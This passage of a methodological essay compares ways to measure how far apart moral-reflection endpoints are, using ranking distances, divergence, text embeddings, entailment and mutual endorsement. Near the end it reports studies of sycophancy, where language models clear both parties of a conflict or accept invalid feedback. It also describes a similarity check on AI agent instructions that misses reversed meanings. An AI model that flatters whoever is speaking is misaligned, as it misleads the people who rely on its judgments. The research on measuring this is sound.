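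The themes are also broad. Ethics and Responsibility covers safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency, auditability and controllability. Two models could both rank this theme first and still differ on whether to put privacy or transparency first when the two conflict. Moral dilemmas usually present conflicts of this kind.

### Giving the top more weight

Many people will feel that A and B, who disagree about what matters most, are further apart than A and C, who disagree about what matters least. A simple remedy is to weight each reversed pair by 1/k, where k is the highest position either value holds in either ranking, counting the top position as 1. The distance from A to B is then 1, and from A to C it is 1/4.

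This measure violates the triangle inequality. Suppose we move fairness to the top of A and then swap welfare and honesty, so that A's top three values end up in reverse order. The first step has distance 2 and the second has distance 1/2, but the direct distance from A to the final ranking is 3.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii designed a more elaborate version for comparing search results. They assign a weight to each exchange of neighbouring positions and calculate the average weight per place for every item that moves. An item that stays in place has an average of 1. Each reversed pair then adds the product of its two items' averages to the distance. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 from the top down, A is at distance 1 from B and only 1/16 from C. The same two steps are a counterexample to their claim that this measure satisfies the triangle inequality. Their argument converts position weights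 into item weights, which change with the rankings being compared.

A version that does work defines the distance between two rankings as the smallest total weight of swaps between neighbouring values that turns one ranking into the other. Duddy and Piggins similarly count steps between judgment sets.

| Measure | Fairness to the top | Welfare and honesty exchanged | Both steps | Directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
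| One over the higher position | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Kumar and Vassilvitskii | 1.125 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 2.0625 |
| Cheapest series of exchanges | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

With the same costs, the cheapest series still gives 1 for A and B and 1/4 for A and C.

All of these measures need both endpoints to rank the same values. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) gives this as one of two reasons for replacing Kendall's measure with rank-biased overlap, the other being that Kendall's treats all positions alike. Reflection can easily produce endpoints with different lists, for instance if one person comes to value natural beauty for its own sake and the other never considers it. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap for lists that are incomplete or share only some members. At each depth d, we take the top d items of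 both rankings and compute the share they have in common, A_d. The overlap is a weighted average of these shares, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write as

RBO = ((1 − p)/p) · Σ A_d · p^d

where p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top.

A and B share no values at depth 1 and all of them from depth 2 on. A and C differ only at depth 4, where they share three values out of four. If we count every depth beyond five as full agreement and take 1 − RBO as the distance, then with p = 0.9, B is 0.10 from A and C is 0.018 from A. With p = 0.5, those distances are 0.50 and 0.016. B is therefore about five times as far from A as C is under the first choice of p and 32 times as far under the second, and nothing about the endpoints determines which p to use.

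The top of a search ranking deserves more weight because few people read the second page. For values, the reason has to come from the conflicts they are involved in. Conflicts between two values provide no such reason, because swapping the bottom two values in a ranking changes exactly as many verdicts as swapping the top two. But many real conflicts involve more than two values. Suppose that each value at stake favours a different option, and that an endpoint chooses the option favoured by the value it ranks highest. Five values form 26 combinations of two or more. A and B decide differently in the 8 combinations that include both welfare and honesty, while A and C decide differently only when liberty and loyalty alone are at stake, which is 1 combination. If all combinations were equally common, B would be eight times as far from A as C is. The right weights, like the right mix of dilemmas,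 depend on which cases arise and how often.

### What ranks leave out

A ranking records which of two values comes first but not by how much. Suppose three endpoints divide their concern between welfare and honesty. The first gives them 51% and 49%, the second 49% and 51%, and the third 90% and 10%. By rank, the first and third are identical, and the second is as far from them as possible. Yet the first two will agree on almost every case where more is at stake for one value than the other, while the third will tell a serious lie to spare someone a mild disappointment. For this reason, Bhamidipati and Pal (2009), in *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, suggest comparing the underlying scores and define a generalised Kendall distance that accounts for the spacing between them.

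Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares, P and Q, each adding up to 1. We average them to get M and then measure how far each is from the average:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with nothing in common. For the endpoints just described, the divergence is about 0.0003 between the first two and 0.14 between the first and third, so the near-tie no longer counts as a major disagreement.

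Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, report this divergence alongside two other measures. They wanted language models to give advice that fits a person's priorities, and used profiles of 19 values based on a 57-item questionnaire. Another model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value. Spearman's correlation measured how well the advice preserved the person's ordering of the relevant values. They added the divergence because the correlation ignores magnitude. Advice that strongly expresses someone's top value can get the same correlation as advice that barely distinguishes it from the rest. Their third measure, top-k overlap, compares the person's k highest values with the k highest in the advice. It is the number of values in both sets divided by the number in either.

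The added measures also have gaps. Top-k overlap depends heavily on the cutoff. For example, A and B score 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. The divergence measures how differently the endpoints distribute concern, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee that they rank the same value first. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's main experiment, the same method scored best on all three measures and the same method scored worst, but the order of the methods in between could vary with the measure. Giving the model a person's full profile matched the top value more often than a technique that alters the model's internal activations (0.337 against 0.322), but preserved the order less well (0.292 against 0.336).

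The spacing makes a large difference in Lau and colleagues' comparison of language models with people. They asked 75 models and 376 Americans to rate the importance of the six themes from 0 to 10, using two statements for each theme. On average, people rated Agency 3.55 and the other themes about 7, while the models rated Agency 1.79 and the others about 9.3. Lau and colleagues conclude that most models reproduced the human ordering but many exaggerated the differences.

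The averages support the claim of exaggeration, but the claim about ordering is much weaker than it looks because it relies on ordinary correlations between ratings. The two sets of averages have a correlation of about 0.98, almost entirely because both put Agency far below everything else. Their Spearman correlation is only about 0.49, and among the five other themes half of the ten pairs are in opposite order. Four models gave 10 to all five of these themes and 0 to Agency on every run, so they expressed no order among the five, yet their ratings still had a correlation of .983 with the human ratings. The Spearman correlation is also uninformative on its own, because it ignores the size of differences. The five human averages lie within three quarters of a point of each other, so the reversed pairs may reflect differences that hardly anyone would care about.

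Ties cause a further difficulty because a ranking doesn't show why two items are tied. Someone who has thought about honesty and welfare and considers them equally important would have the same tie in their ranking as someone who has never had to choose between them and may still go either way. Corsi and Urbano distinguish between items that really share a position and items whose order we don't know. In the second case, one can average the measure over all the possible orders.

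### Inferring priorities from choices

Asking for a ranking yields what an endpoint professes, which may not match how it decides. The alternative is to work backwards from choices:

1. Collect dilemmas with two possible actions, and list the values that support each action.
2. Give every value the same starting score.
3. After each choice, raise the scores of the values behind the chosen action and lower the scores of the values behind the other, by more if the choice was surprising given the scores so far.
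4. Once all the choices are in, rank the values by score.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, ranked 301 values across 1,360 everyday dilemmas using TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. They treated the values behind each action as a team whose strength is the sum of its members' scores. Counting wins would give every value on the winning team equal credit, whereas TrueSkill can use other dilemmas to estimate which value was responsible.

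In the worked example, all values start with a score of 25. A model picks an action backed by honesty, compassion and three other values over one backed by privacy and independence. The winners' scores rise to only 25.013, because five equally rated values were already likely to beat two. The model then picks an action backed by honesty, courage and integrity over one backed by compassion and three others. Honesty rises to about 29.5 and compassion falls to about 20.6. The inferred ranking therefore depends partly on how many values annotators attach to each action.

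The procedure also produces a ranking even when the choices don't fit one. Someone might favour honesty over welfare, welfare over loyalty, and loyalty over honesty. Each choice could be reasonable in its context, but no priority order yields all three, and the scores alone would not show this. A researcher should report how many of the choices her inferred ranking reproduces. If it gets a third of them wrong, the Kendall distance to another such ranking means little.

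Nair and Wang studied whether the priorities that models reveal in short answers carry over to long ones. They tested models from five families, before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and human preferences. Each model gave short answers that only named the action it chose, and long answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments on the question, beginning with those reflecting the values it preferred. Another model identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it tended to appear.

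The priorities from short answers correlated only weakly with those from long answers. Priorities from long answers of different lengths often correlated weakly too, although the 10- and 20-argument versions were closer to each other than to the 5-argument version. The further training modestly improved the match between short and long answers, but did not reliably make long answers of different lengths more consistent. Models were more consistent about everyday dilemmas than about public issues such as crime and technology.

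The models may still have stable priorities. Choosing an action and deciding which argument to put first are different tasks, and many of the 301 values probably came up too rarely for a precise score. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But the result does rule out inferring one endpoint's priorities from its choices and another's from its essays, because we could then find a considerable distance between two copies of the same model.

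By contrast, Lau and colleagues found stable rankings when they gave models six broad themes with definitions and asked only for an order. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most, but a short list of broad themes leaves a model little room to vary. High agreement on such a list is weak evidence of agreement on the narrower values that people weigh in actual decisions.

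### One label, different contents

Comparing rankings assumes that a value such as fairness means roughly the same thing at both endpoints. Suppose two people rank all five values as A does. In the village that is short of water, both put fairness above liberty and would take control of the private wells. One would give every household the same amount because she thinks fairness means equal shares, while the other would give more to the families who dug the wells because he thinks fairness means rewarding contribution. Their Kendall distance is 0 even though they disagree about how to divide the water.

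This could happen with the labels in Lau and colleagues' study. One of the two statements for Social Good was that AI produces "clear, relevant, and useful outputs", and the other was that it benefits society. An assistant that helps its user write misleading advertisements might do well on the first and badly on the second. People's ratings of the two statements had a correlation of .77, so those who considered one important tended to consider the other important too. But the correlation doesn't show how often the two conflict in practice, or which one people would favour when they do.

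One could reply that the problem is the list, which should have separate entries for "equal shares" and "reward for contribution". That would expose this particular disagreement, but "equal shares" is also open to interpretation (per household or per person?), and every new entry changes the implicit weights of the others. At some point the entries become so specific that ranking them amounts to giving verdicts on cases.

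The objection is especially serious for reflection runs, because people often change their minds about what a value covers without changing its rank. Someone who ranks welfare first and then comes to believe that animal suffering matters will still rank welfare first, even if she reverses many of her verdicts. If two runs start from the same value system and only one includes this change, their endpoints will be at Kendall distance 0.

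We can test for such differences by using the rankings to predict verdicts. If two endpoints rank five values alike, they should agree on new dilemmas that set those values against each other, and on questions that involve only one value, such as which of two ways to share the water is fairer. Where they don't, they disagree in a way that the shared label doesn't show.

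## Third view: endpoints are close when their written statements are similar

Moral reflection usually ends in prose. Someone who reflects on what nurses may tell dying patients might conclude that honesty comes before welfare, except when a patient has asked not to know. A ranking of values can't express that exception, and a list of dilemmas captures it only if the list includes such a patient. Comparing what two reasoners wrote requires no fixed list of cases or values, so it can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. For example, one statement may have a paragraph on what we owe to future generations while the other never mentions them. This is an advantage because reflection can lead to views that nobody held at the start.

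The same measure applies to starting values, which people can usually write down even when those values are too disorderly to rank. A computer can also easily compare thousands of statements. But a statement, like a reported ranking, may not match how its author decides.

### From a text to a number

The simplest way to compare texts is to count words. Take three sentences:

1. Where they conflict, welfare outweighs honesty.
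2. Where they conflict, honesty outweighs welfare.
3. Where they conflict, loyalty outweighs liberty.

We give every word its own coordinate and record how often each sentence contains it.

| Sentence | where | they | conflict | outweighs | welfare | honesty | loyalty | liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

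Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists of numbers, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when the texts share no words. Sentences 1 and 2 share all six words, so their cosine is 6/6 = 1. Sentence 3 shares four words with each of them, so its cosine with each is 4/6, or about 0.67. This ordering is backwards, because endpoint C accepts both sentence 1 and sentence 3, but nobody can consistently accept both 1 and 2. Ignoring the four words that all three sentences share doesn't help, because sentence 3 then scores 0 against the others while 1 and 2 still score 1 against each other.

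An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that replaces these counts with numbers it has learned. It typically works as follows.

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The network assigns each token a list of numbers (a vector) and keeps track of its position.
3. Layer by layer, it adjusts each token's vector in light of the other tokens, so "welfare" gets a different vector before "outweighs" than after it.
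4. It pools the token vectors into one, either by averaging them or by using the vector of a single designated token.

Because of the third step, learned embeddings reflect word order, so sentences 1 and 2 no longer get identical vectors. The distance between the two vectors depends on the encoder.

Encoders have a length limit, so researchers often split a long statement into passages, embed each one and average the results. Averaging can hide a contradiction. Suppose two statements each have ten passages on ten unrelated topics, and embeddings of passages on different topics have cosine 0. Nine passages are the same in both statements, while the tenth contradicts its counterpart but has cosine 0.96 with it. The averages then have cosine (9 + 0.96)/10 = 0.996.

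Researchers also often use 1 minus the cosine as a distance, but this violates the triangle inequality. If three vectors lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance between neighboring vectors is 0.29, while the distance from the first to the last is 1, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. The angle between vectors satisfies the inequality.

### Opposed statements about the same topic

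Learned embeddings can still give a claim and its denial very similar vectors. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compared several sentences using the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5. A reference answer and its negation had the second-highest similarity of all the pairs.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that checks whether rewritten instructions for an AI agent still mean the same thing. The program flags a rewrite if the cosine similarity between the old and new versions falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it missed all of them because every one scored at least 0.83. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A better cutoff would hardly have helped, because on one set of texts, instructions weakened from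 "must" to "should" always scored higher than faithful rewrites did.

Other encoders do better. Frias also tested nine set-ups of seven encoders on reversals and paraphrases that shared about equally many words with the original. The usual measure for such a test is the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores as more similar to its original than a randomly chosen reversal does. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best two encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90 across two tasks. Even at 0.90, the reversal scored as more similar in about one comparison in ten. The samples were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, and the texts were short software and clinical instructions, so moral statements may give different results.

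The encoder may register a reversal in meaning even when the cosine barely changes. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoder of a model that matches images with captions. Putting "not" before a phrase moved the phrase's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the original and negated embeddings have equal length, a shift of that size still leaves a cosine of about 0.95 between them.

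Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show how this can happen. Suppose an encoder neatly separated what we want to measure, c, from everything else, z, such as topic and style. The cosine between two texts would be

cos = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) · √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

If z is much larger than c, z dominates the result. Suppose topic has size 3 and stance has size 1. Two statements that take opposite sides on lying might have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Two equally permissive statements about unrelated topics would have a cosine of only 0.1.

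The relative sizes of the coordinates can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model predicts a user's interest in a film by multiplying the user's and film's vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. If we triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, the predictions stay the same. But two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1), with cosine 0, are now at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with cosine 0.8. Steck and colleagues prove that one common training objective leaves this choice of scale open. Another objective makes the cosines unique, though not necessarily good measures of similarity.

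They expect similar problems in deep networks but have not proved it. As one remedy, they suggest training on the cosine directly, which developers of text encoders often do. The meaning of the cosine then depends on which texts the developers treated as similar. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that a standard definition of similarity in this field is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

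### Statements that answer the same question

Suppose two endpoints' statements have a cosine similarity of 0.75. To know whether that is high, we need to know the typical similarity between statements that express different values.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers drawn from all the requests. They concluded that different models converge on similar ideas.

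Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison, since most of them answer different requests. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median cosine similarity was 0.72 when a clustering algorithm sorted the ideas and 0.70 when a language model did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so there is probably some convergence, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggested. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. Neither study measured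 how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

Statements of values also answer a shared question, so two endpoints with quite different values might still have a cosine of 0.75, at least with this encoder. To find out, a researcher should give the same instructions to people who clearly disagree and measure the cosines between their statements. She also needs the noise floor, which she can get by comparing statements from reruns that started with the same values.

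### Making an encoder respond to values

To reduce the influence of topic and style, Li and colleagues suggest keeping only the sentences that bear on what is being measured, rewriting texts to a common length and tone, or training the encoder to ignore topic. They also suggest having a language model write a neutral version of each text, on the same topic but without the position, and measuring how the original differs from it. In the example above, subtracting the neutral vector (3, 0) from both statements leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Real embeddings don't separate topic from position this cleanly, and Li and colleagues did not include this method in their worked example. Rewriting can also alter the position itself, since a model that evens out the tone of a text may turn "must" into "should", and we have seen that an encoder can fail to detect the change.

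Several versions of a measure can agree because they share the same fault, so agreement among encoders is weaker evidence than it may seem. Li and colleagues scored 2,000 online comments for gratitude in eight ways, varying the encoder, the pooling and the clean-up of the text. The eight versions agreed well (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet topic alone predicted 78% of the variation in such a score. Some of that is legitimate, because they measured topic by the words used, and words like "thanks" express gratitude.

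Another option is to train an encoder on values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) labelled texts by the value they concern, on up to three levels from general to specific, and by direction, meaning whether they support or oppose that value. They then trained an existing encoder to place texts close together if they shared both a value and a direction. They evaluated it by comparing its cosine similarities with a score that gives each pair of texts 1 point for every shared level and 0.5 for a shared direction.

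| Pair of texts | Shared levels | Same direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support caring | 3 | yes | 3.5 |
| One supports caring, the other opposes it | 3 | no | 3 |
| One supports caring, the other supports dependability | 2 | yes | 2.5 |

By this score, someone who cares for others is closer to someone who rejects caring than to someone who values being dependable. This makes sense for finding out which values a text is about, but not for measuring how far apart two endpoints are. The new encoder's cosines tracked the score over 50% better than the original encoder's did, but this is little evidence of how well the new encoder separates supporters from opponents. It may separate them quite well, given how Kim and colleagues trained it.

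Researchers also build classifiers specifically for stance, which Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, define as being for or against a given target. They distinguish stance from tone, since a person can support a cause in angry language. Some classifiers have struggled to separate the two, and Garg and Caragea (2024), in *Stanceformer*, report that earlier models performed about as well with or without information about the target. Even a perfect classifier would need a list of targets, so we would again be comparing answers to fixed questions, which the third view was supposed to avoid.

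### Splitting statements into claims

A person or a language model can read a statement for what it claims instead of turning the whole statement into one vector. Schaeffer and colleagues did a simple version of this by having a language model name what each metaphor compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, from a plot of the embeddings. In 2,150 answers from the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90% and weaving in only 3%.

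For statements of values, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Split each statement into claims that someone could accept or reject separately.
2. Compare every claim in one statement with every claim in the other, and decide whether they match, contradict each other or neither.
3. If the statements contain p and q claims, of which m match, calculate the distance as 1 − 2m/(p + q), and report contradictions separately.

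This handles reversals correctly in principle, because sentences 1 and 2 now count as a contradiction. But the distance depends on how many comparisons each author writes down. Suppose A and B each rank their values in four claims, comparing each value with the next one down. Two of the claims match (fairness outweighs liberty, and liberty outweighs loyalty), so the distance is 0.5. If both had written out all ten comparisons, nine would match and the distance would be 0.1.

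Part of the problem is that claims can together imply something that none of them implies alone. A writes that honesty outweighs fairness. B does not, but B's claims that honesty outweighs welfare and welfare outweighs fairness imply it. If we check each of A's four claims against B's whole statement, three follow from it and one contradicts it. This check is better, but it doesn't settle how to treat claims on topics the other statement doesn't address. Someone who never mentions animals may not have thought about them, or may think it too obvious to mention that cruelty to them is wrong.

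A common test for whether two claims match is entailment. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two claims say the same thing if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction isn't enough. "A nurse may lie to a dying patient" entails "lying is sometimes permissible", but the second claim doesn't entail the first.

We can also use mutual entailment to group the conclusions of many runs. Suppose we rerun a reflection ten times and get seven statements that the nurse may lie and three that she may not. The groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, is about 0.88. Raising 2 to this power gives the effective number of positions, about 1.8. Researchers use this entropy, called semantic entropy, to study how much a language model's answers to a question vary in meaning. It measures how evenly the answers are divided among the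 groups, but not how far apart the groups are. A seven-to-three split over only whether the nurse should consult a doctor first would give the same result.

All this depends on judging entailment correctly. Frias tried replacing the cosine with a model trained to detect entailment. The model distinguished faithful rewrites from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of instructions, but only 0.53 on a second set from a separate writing session. The second set contained only 40 rewrites, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Larger language models may do better, though they also make errors when judging entailment.

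Even a low error rate can matter because there are so many pairs of claims to compare. Two statements with 20 distinct claims each give 400 pairs, of which at most 20 can be real matches. If the two endpoints share only five claims, a method that wrongly matches 2% of the other 395 pairs would add about eight false matches, more than doubling the apparent agreement.

### Testing a measure with planted pairs

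A researcher can check any of these methods on her own material by adding pairs of passages whose relation she already knows. The method should score paraphrases as close and reversals as far apart. For example, she might take the passage "A nurse may lie to a dying patient to spare him distress" and write four versions of it.

| | Nearly the same words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | A nurse may lie to a dying patient to spare him any distress. | Nursing staff are free to deceive people near death if the truth would upset them. |
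| Opposite position | A nurse may not lie to a dying patient to spare him distress. | Nursing staff owe people near death the truth, however upsetting it is. |

The two versions on the left each add one word to the original, and both have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it when measured by word counts. A method that tells them apart must therefore use something other than the number of shared words. The versions on the right test whether the method can identify a position when it is worded differently.

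This test is easy to get wrong because people usually reverse a claim by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words. In the texts that Frias used, naturally written reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%. When Frias compared only these two kinds, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder set-up and task, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every restatement. With wording balanced, the same set-ups scored between 0.44 and 0.82. Frias twice drew a wrong conclusion from unbalanced comparisons and later dropped it.

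The same imbalance could easily distort a study of reflection. Suppose one study has each run revise a shared starting statement, while another has each run write a new statement at the end. In the first, two endpoints with opposite priorities may differ by a single word and look close, while in the second, two endpoints that agree may share few words and look far apart. The first study would tend to show convergence and the second divergence, even if the values changed in the same way.

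A full test would go roughly like this:

1. Take several dozen passages from actual endpoint statements and write the four versions of each. Make sure that the paraphrases and reversals in each column share about equally many words with the original.
2. Ask people who have not seen the scores to confirm which versions keep the position.
3. Calculate the AUROC for each column separately.
4. Repeat the test on passages by a different writer before relying on the method.

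The third step matters because a single cutoff may not work for both columns. In Frias's tests, the best cutoffs for close and distant wording typically differed by about 0.26. The fourth step helps rule out methods that only suit one writer's habits. When Frias corrected the cosine for the number of shared words, balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one set of texts but 0.53 on a separately written set (chance is 0.5).

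Smaller changes are also worth planting, such as replacing "must" with "should" or "never" with "rarely". These should score between paraphrases and reversals. Reflection often changes views this way, and someone who moves from "never lie" to "rarely lie" may act differently in exactly the cases she was reflecting on. If a measure fails on these pairs, a researcher can still use it to find passages on the same subject in two long statements, and then have someone read them.

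## Fourth view: endpoints are close when each accepts the other's conclusions

One hospital adviser might let the nurse lie while another would have her tell the truth. A list of their verdicts records the disagreement but doesn't show whether it matters to either of them. Each might find the other's advice acceptable, or one might consider the other's a betrayal of the patient. On this view, we find out by asking them, so the endpoints themselves decide which differences count, and nobody else has to divide up the values or train an encoder.

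The view is most attractive when two people have thought as carefully as they can and still differ. They may have no neutral standard for deciding who went wrong, but each can judge the other's conclusion by her own standard. If each could live with what the other concluded, they have little left to fight about, even if their verdicts, rankings and statements all differ. Yudkowsky was content for extrapolation to have several results as long as people ended up somewhere good, and "good" here could mean that people in each outcome would accept the other outcomes.

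Reflection may itself lead someone to accept conclusions she doesn't share, so accepting them need not be a sign of indifference. *Utilitarianism Multiplicity and Liberalism* (2014) argues that someone whose idea of the good life changes from one situation to another should not impose a single idea on every situation, but should tolerate the variety within certain limits.

### Four things "endorse" can mean

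Suppose that in the four dilemmas from the invented example that set welfare against honesty, A prefers that the nurse lie but considers either choice permissible, while B considers the lie wrong. They agree completely about the other four. Whether each endorses the other's conclusions depends on which question we ask.

1. Is the conclusion true? B concludes that the nurse must not lie. A thinks that she may, so A considers B's conclusion false.
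2. Is it permissible to act on it? A thinks so, because telling the truth is one of the two things that A permits. B does not think it permissible to act on A's choice.
3. Is it a reasonable result of reflection? Each may think that the other started from sensible convictions, weighed the right considerations and still got it wrong.
4. Would I accept being governed by it? A might object to a hospital rule against all such lies, because the rule takes away a choice that A thinks nurses should have. B might accept a rule that leaves the choice to the nurse, much as many people think it wrong to lie to a friend but don't want a law against it.

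If we complete the example in this way, the numbers of accepted conclusions are as follows.

| Question | B's conclusions that A accepts | A's conclusions that B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Is it permissible to act on it? | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Is it a reasonable result? | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Would I accept being governed by it? | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Asking whether the other's verdicts are true reduces this view to the first. If both endpoints have a verdict on every case, each will consider the other's verdict true exactly when it matches its own, so the share accepted is 1 minus the Hamming distance. The other questions can yield high acceptance even where verdicts differ. Which endpoint is more accepting can also depend on the question, and here it is A if we ask about permissibility and B if we ask about being governed. A researcher who only asks "Do you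 endorse this?" won't know which of these questions the endpoint answered.

People also accept things in a weaker sense. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes common ground as the propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. Someone who accepts a conclusion only in this sense may take it back once something depends on it.

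### Counting in each direction

The endorsement rate from x to y is the share of y's conclusions that x accepts:

a(x, y) = (number of y's conclusions that x accepts) / (number of y's conclusions)

If acceptance means permissibility, a(A, B) is 1 and a(B, A) is 0.5. If the distance is 1 − a, the distance from A to B is 0, but the distance from B to A is 0.5, so the measure is not symmetric. It also violates identity, because A and B are different endpoints and the distance from A to B is 0. Like the Hamming distance, the acceptance rate depends on the list of cases. On the list drawn from family disputes, B would accept 7 of A's 8 conclusions.

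Acceptance, like closeness within a threshold, need not be transitive. Suppose people rate how freely nurses may lie to dying patients, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (whenever it spares distress), and each accepts any conclusion within two points of her own. People at 1 and 3 accept each other's conclusions, as do people at 3 and 5, but people at 1 and 5 reject each other's. The first two pairs are at distance 0 and the third is at distance 1, which violates the triangle inequality even though all the acceptance is mutual. A researcher who compared every endpoint with a reference endpoint at 3 would find complete acceptance and could easily miss the conflict between 1 and 5.

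Researchers who want one number for a pair can average the two rates or take the lower one. For A and B, the average is 0.75 and the lower rate is 0.5. But the average is also 0.75 when each endpoint rejects two of the other's eight conclusions, and the lower rate is also 0.5 when each rejects four. Neither summary shows that A and B both accept B's conclusions in all eight cases. If they had to share a hospital, they could follow B throughout and neither would think anyone had acted wrongly.

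It may be better to report the share of cases in which at least one of the two conclusions is acceptable to both endpoints. For A and B this is 8 of 8. For two endpoints that each reject two of the other's conclusions, it is 8 of 8 if the rejections fall on different cases and 6 of 8 if they fall on the same cases. This requirement is weaker than compatibility, since "the nurse may lie" and "the nurse must not lie" contradict each other even if A accepts both. Unlike regret, all of these counts treat a mild objection the same as a grave one.

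### Endpoints that accept almost anything

The main objection to this view is that a tolerant endpoint looks close to every other endpoint. If A would accept nearly all the conclusions of nearly any endpoint, then its acceptance of B's conclusions mostly reflects A's tolerance and is very weak evidence of how close the two are. A partial remedy is to have A judge conclusions from a wide range of endpoints and report how far its acceptance rate for B's conclusions exceeds its average rate.

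Language models raise a further problem because they often agree with whoever is speaking. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They presented each conflict twice, once from each party's side, and had four models say only whether the narrator was at fault. Gemini 3 Flash cleared both parties in 11% of the conflicts through the interface for software developers and in 21% through the ordinary chat app. The corresponding figures were 20% and 45% for ChatGPT-5.3, 22% and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 82% and 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

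Clearing both parties of blame isn't always a contradiction, because sometimes neither did much wrong and the two versions stress different facts. But that can't explain why ChatGPT's rate more than doubled and DeepSeek's nearly halved when the conflicts stayed the same. An endorsement rate could shift just as much if a researcher switched between the two interfaces.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured agreeableness where experts could say what the judge should have accepted. They had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These models are now old, and feedback on a program is easier to check than a moral conclusion, so the percentages may not carry over. Their formula for what such a judge will report does:

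observed rate = g·h + (1 − g)·f

Here g is the share of conclusions that the judge ought to accept by its own standards, h is the fraction of those conclusions it accepts, and f is the fraction of the remaining conclusions it accepts anyway. With h = 0.96 and f = 0.75, a judge that ought to accept half of another endpoint's conclusions will accept about 86% of them. If it ought to accept none, it will still accept 75%.

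### Adding decoys

The natural reply to the objection is to add decoys, which are conclusions that the judge ought to reject, and mix them in with the real ones. The share of decoys that it accepts is an estimate of f. Conclusions that it clearly ought to accept, such as its own, give an estimate of h. We can then solve the formula for g:

g = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

In the example this gives (0.855 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75) = 0.5, the correct value. But the correction magnifies errors when f is close to h. With 40 decoys, the standard error of f is about 0.07, and raising or lowering f by that much changes g to about 0.25 or 0.63. A judge that accepts three quarters of the decoys is nearly useless even after correction, so the researcher would do better to look for instructions that make it more discriminating.

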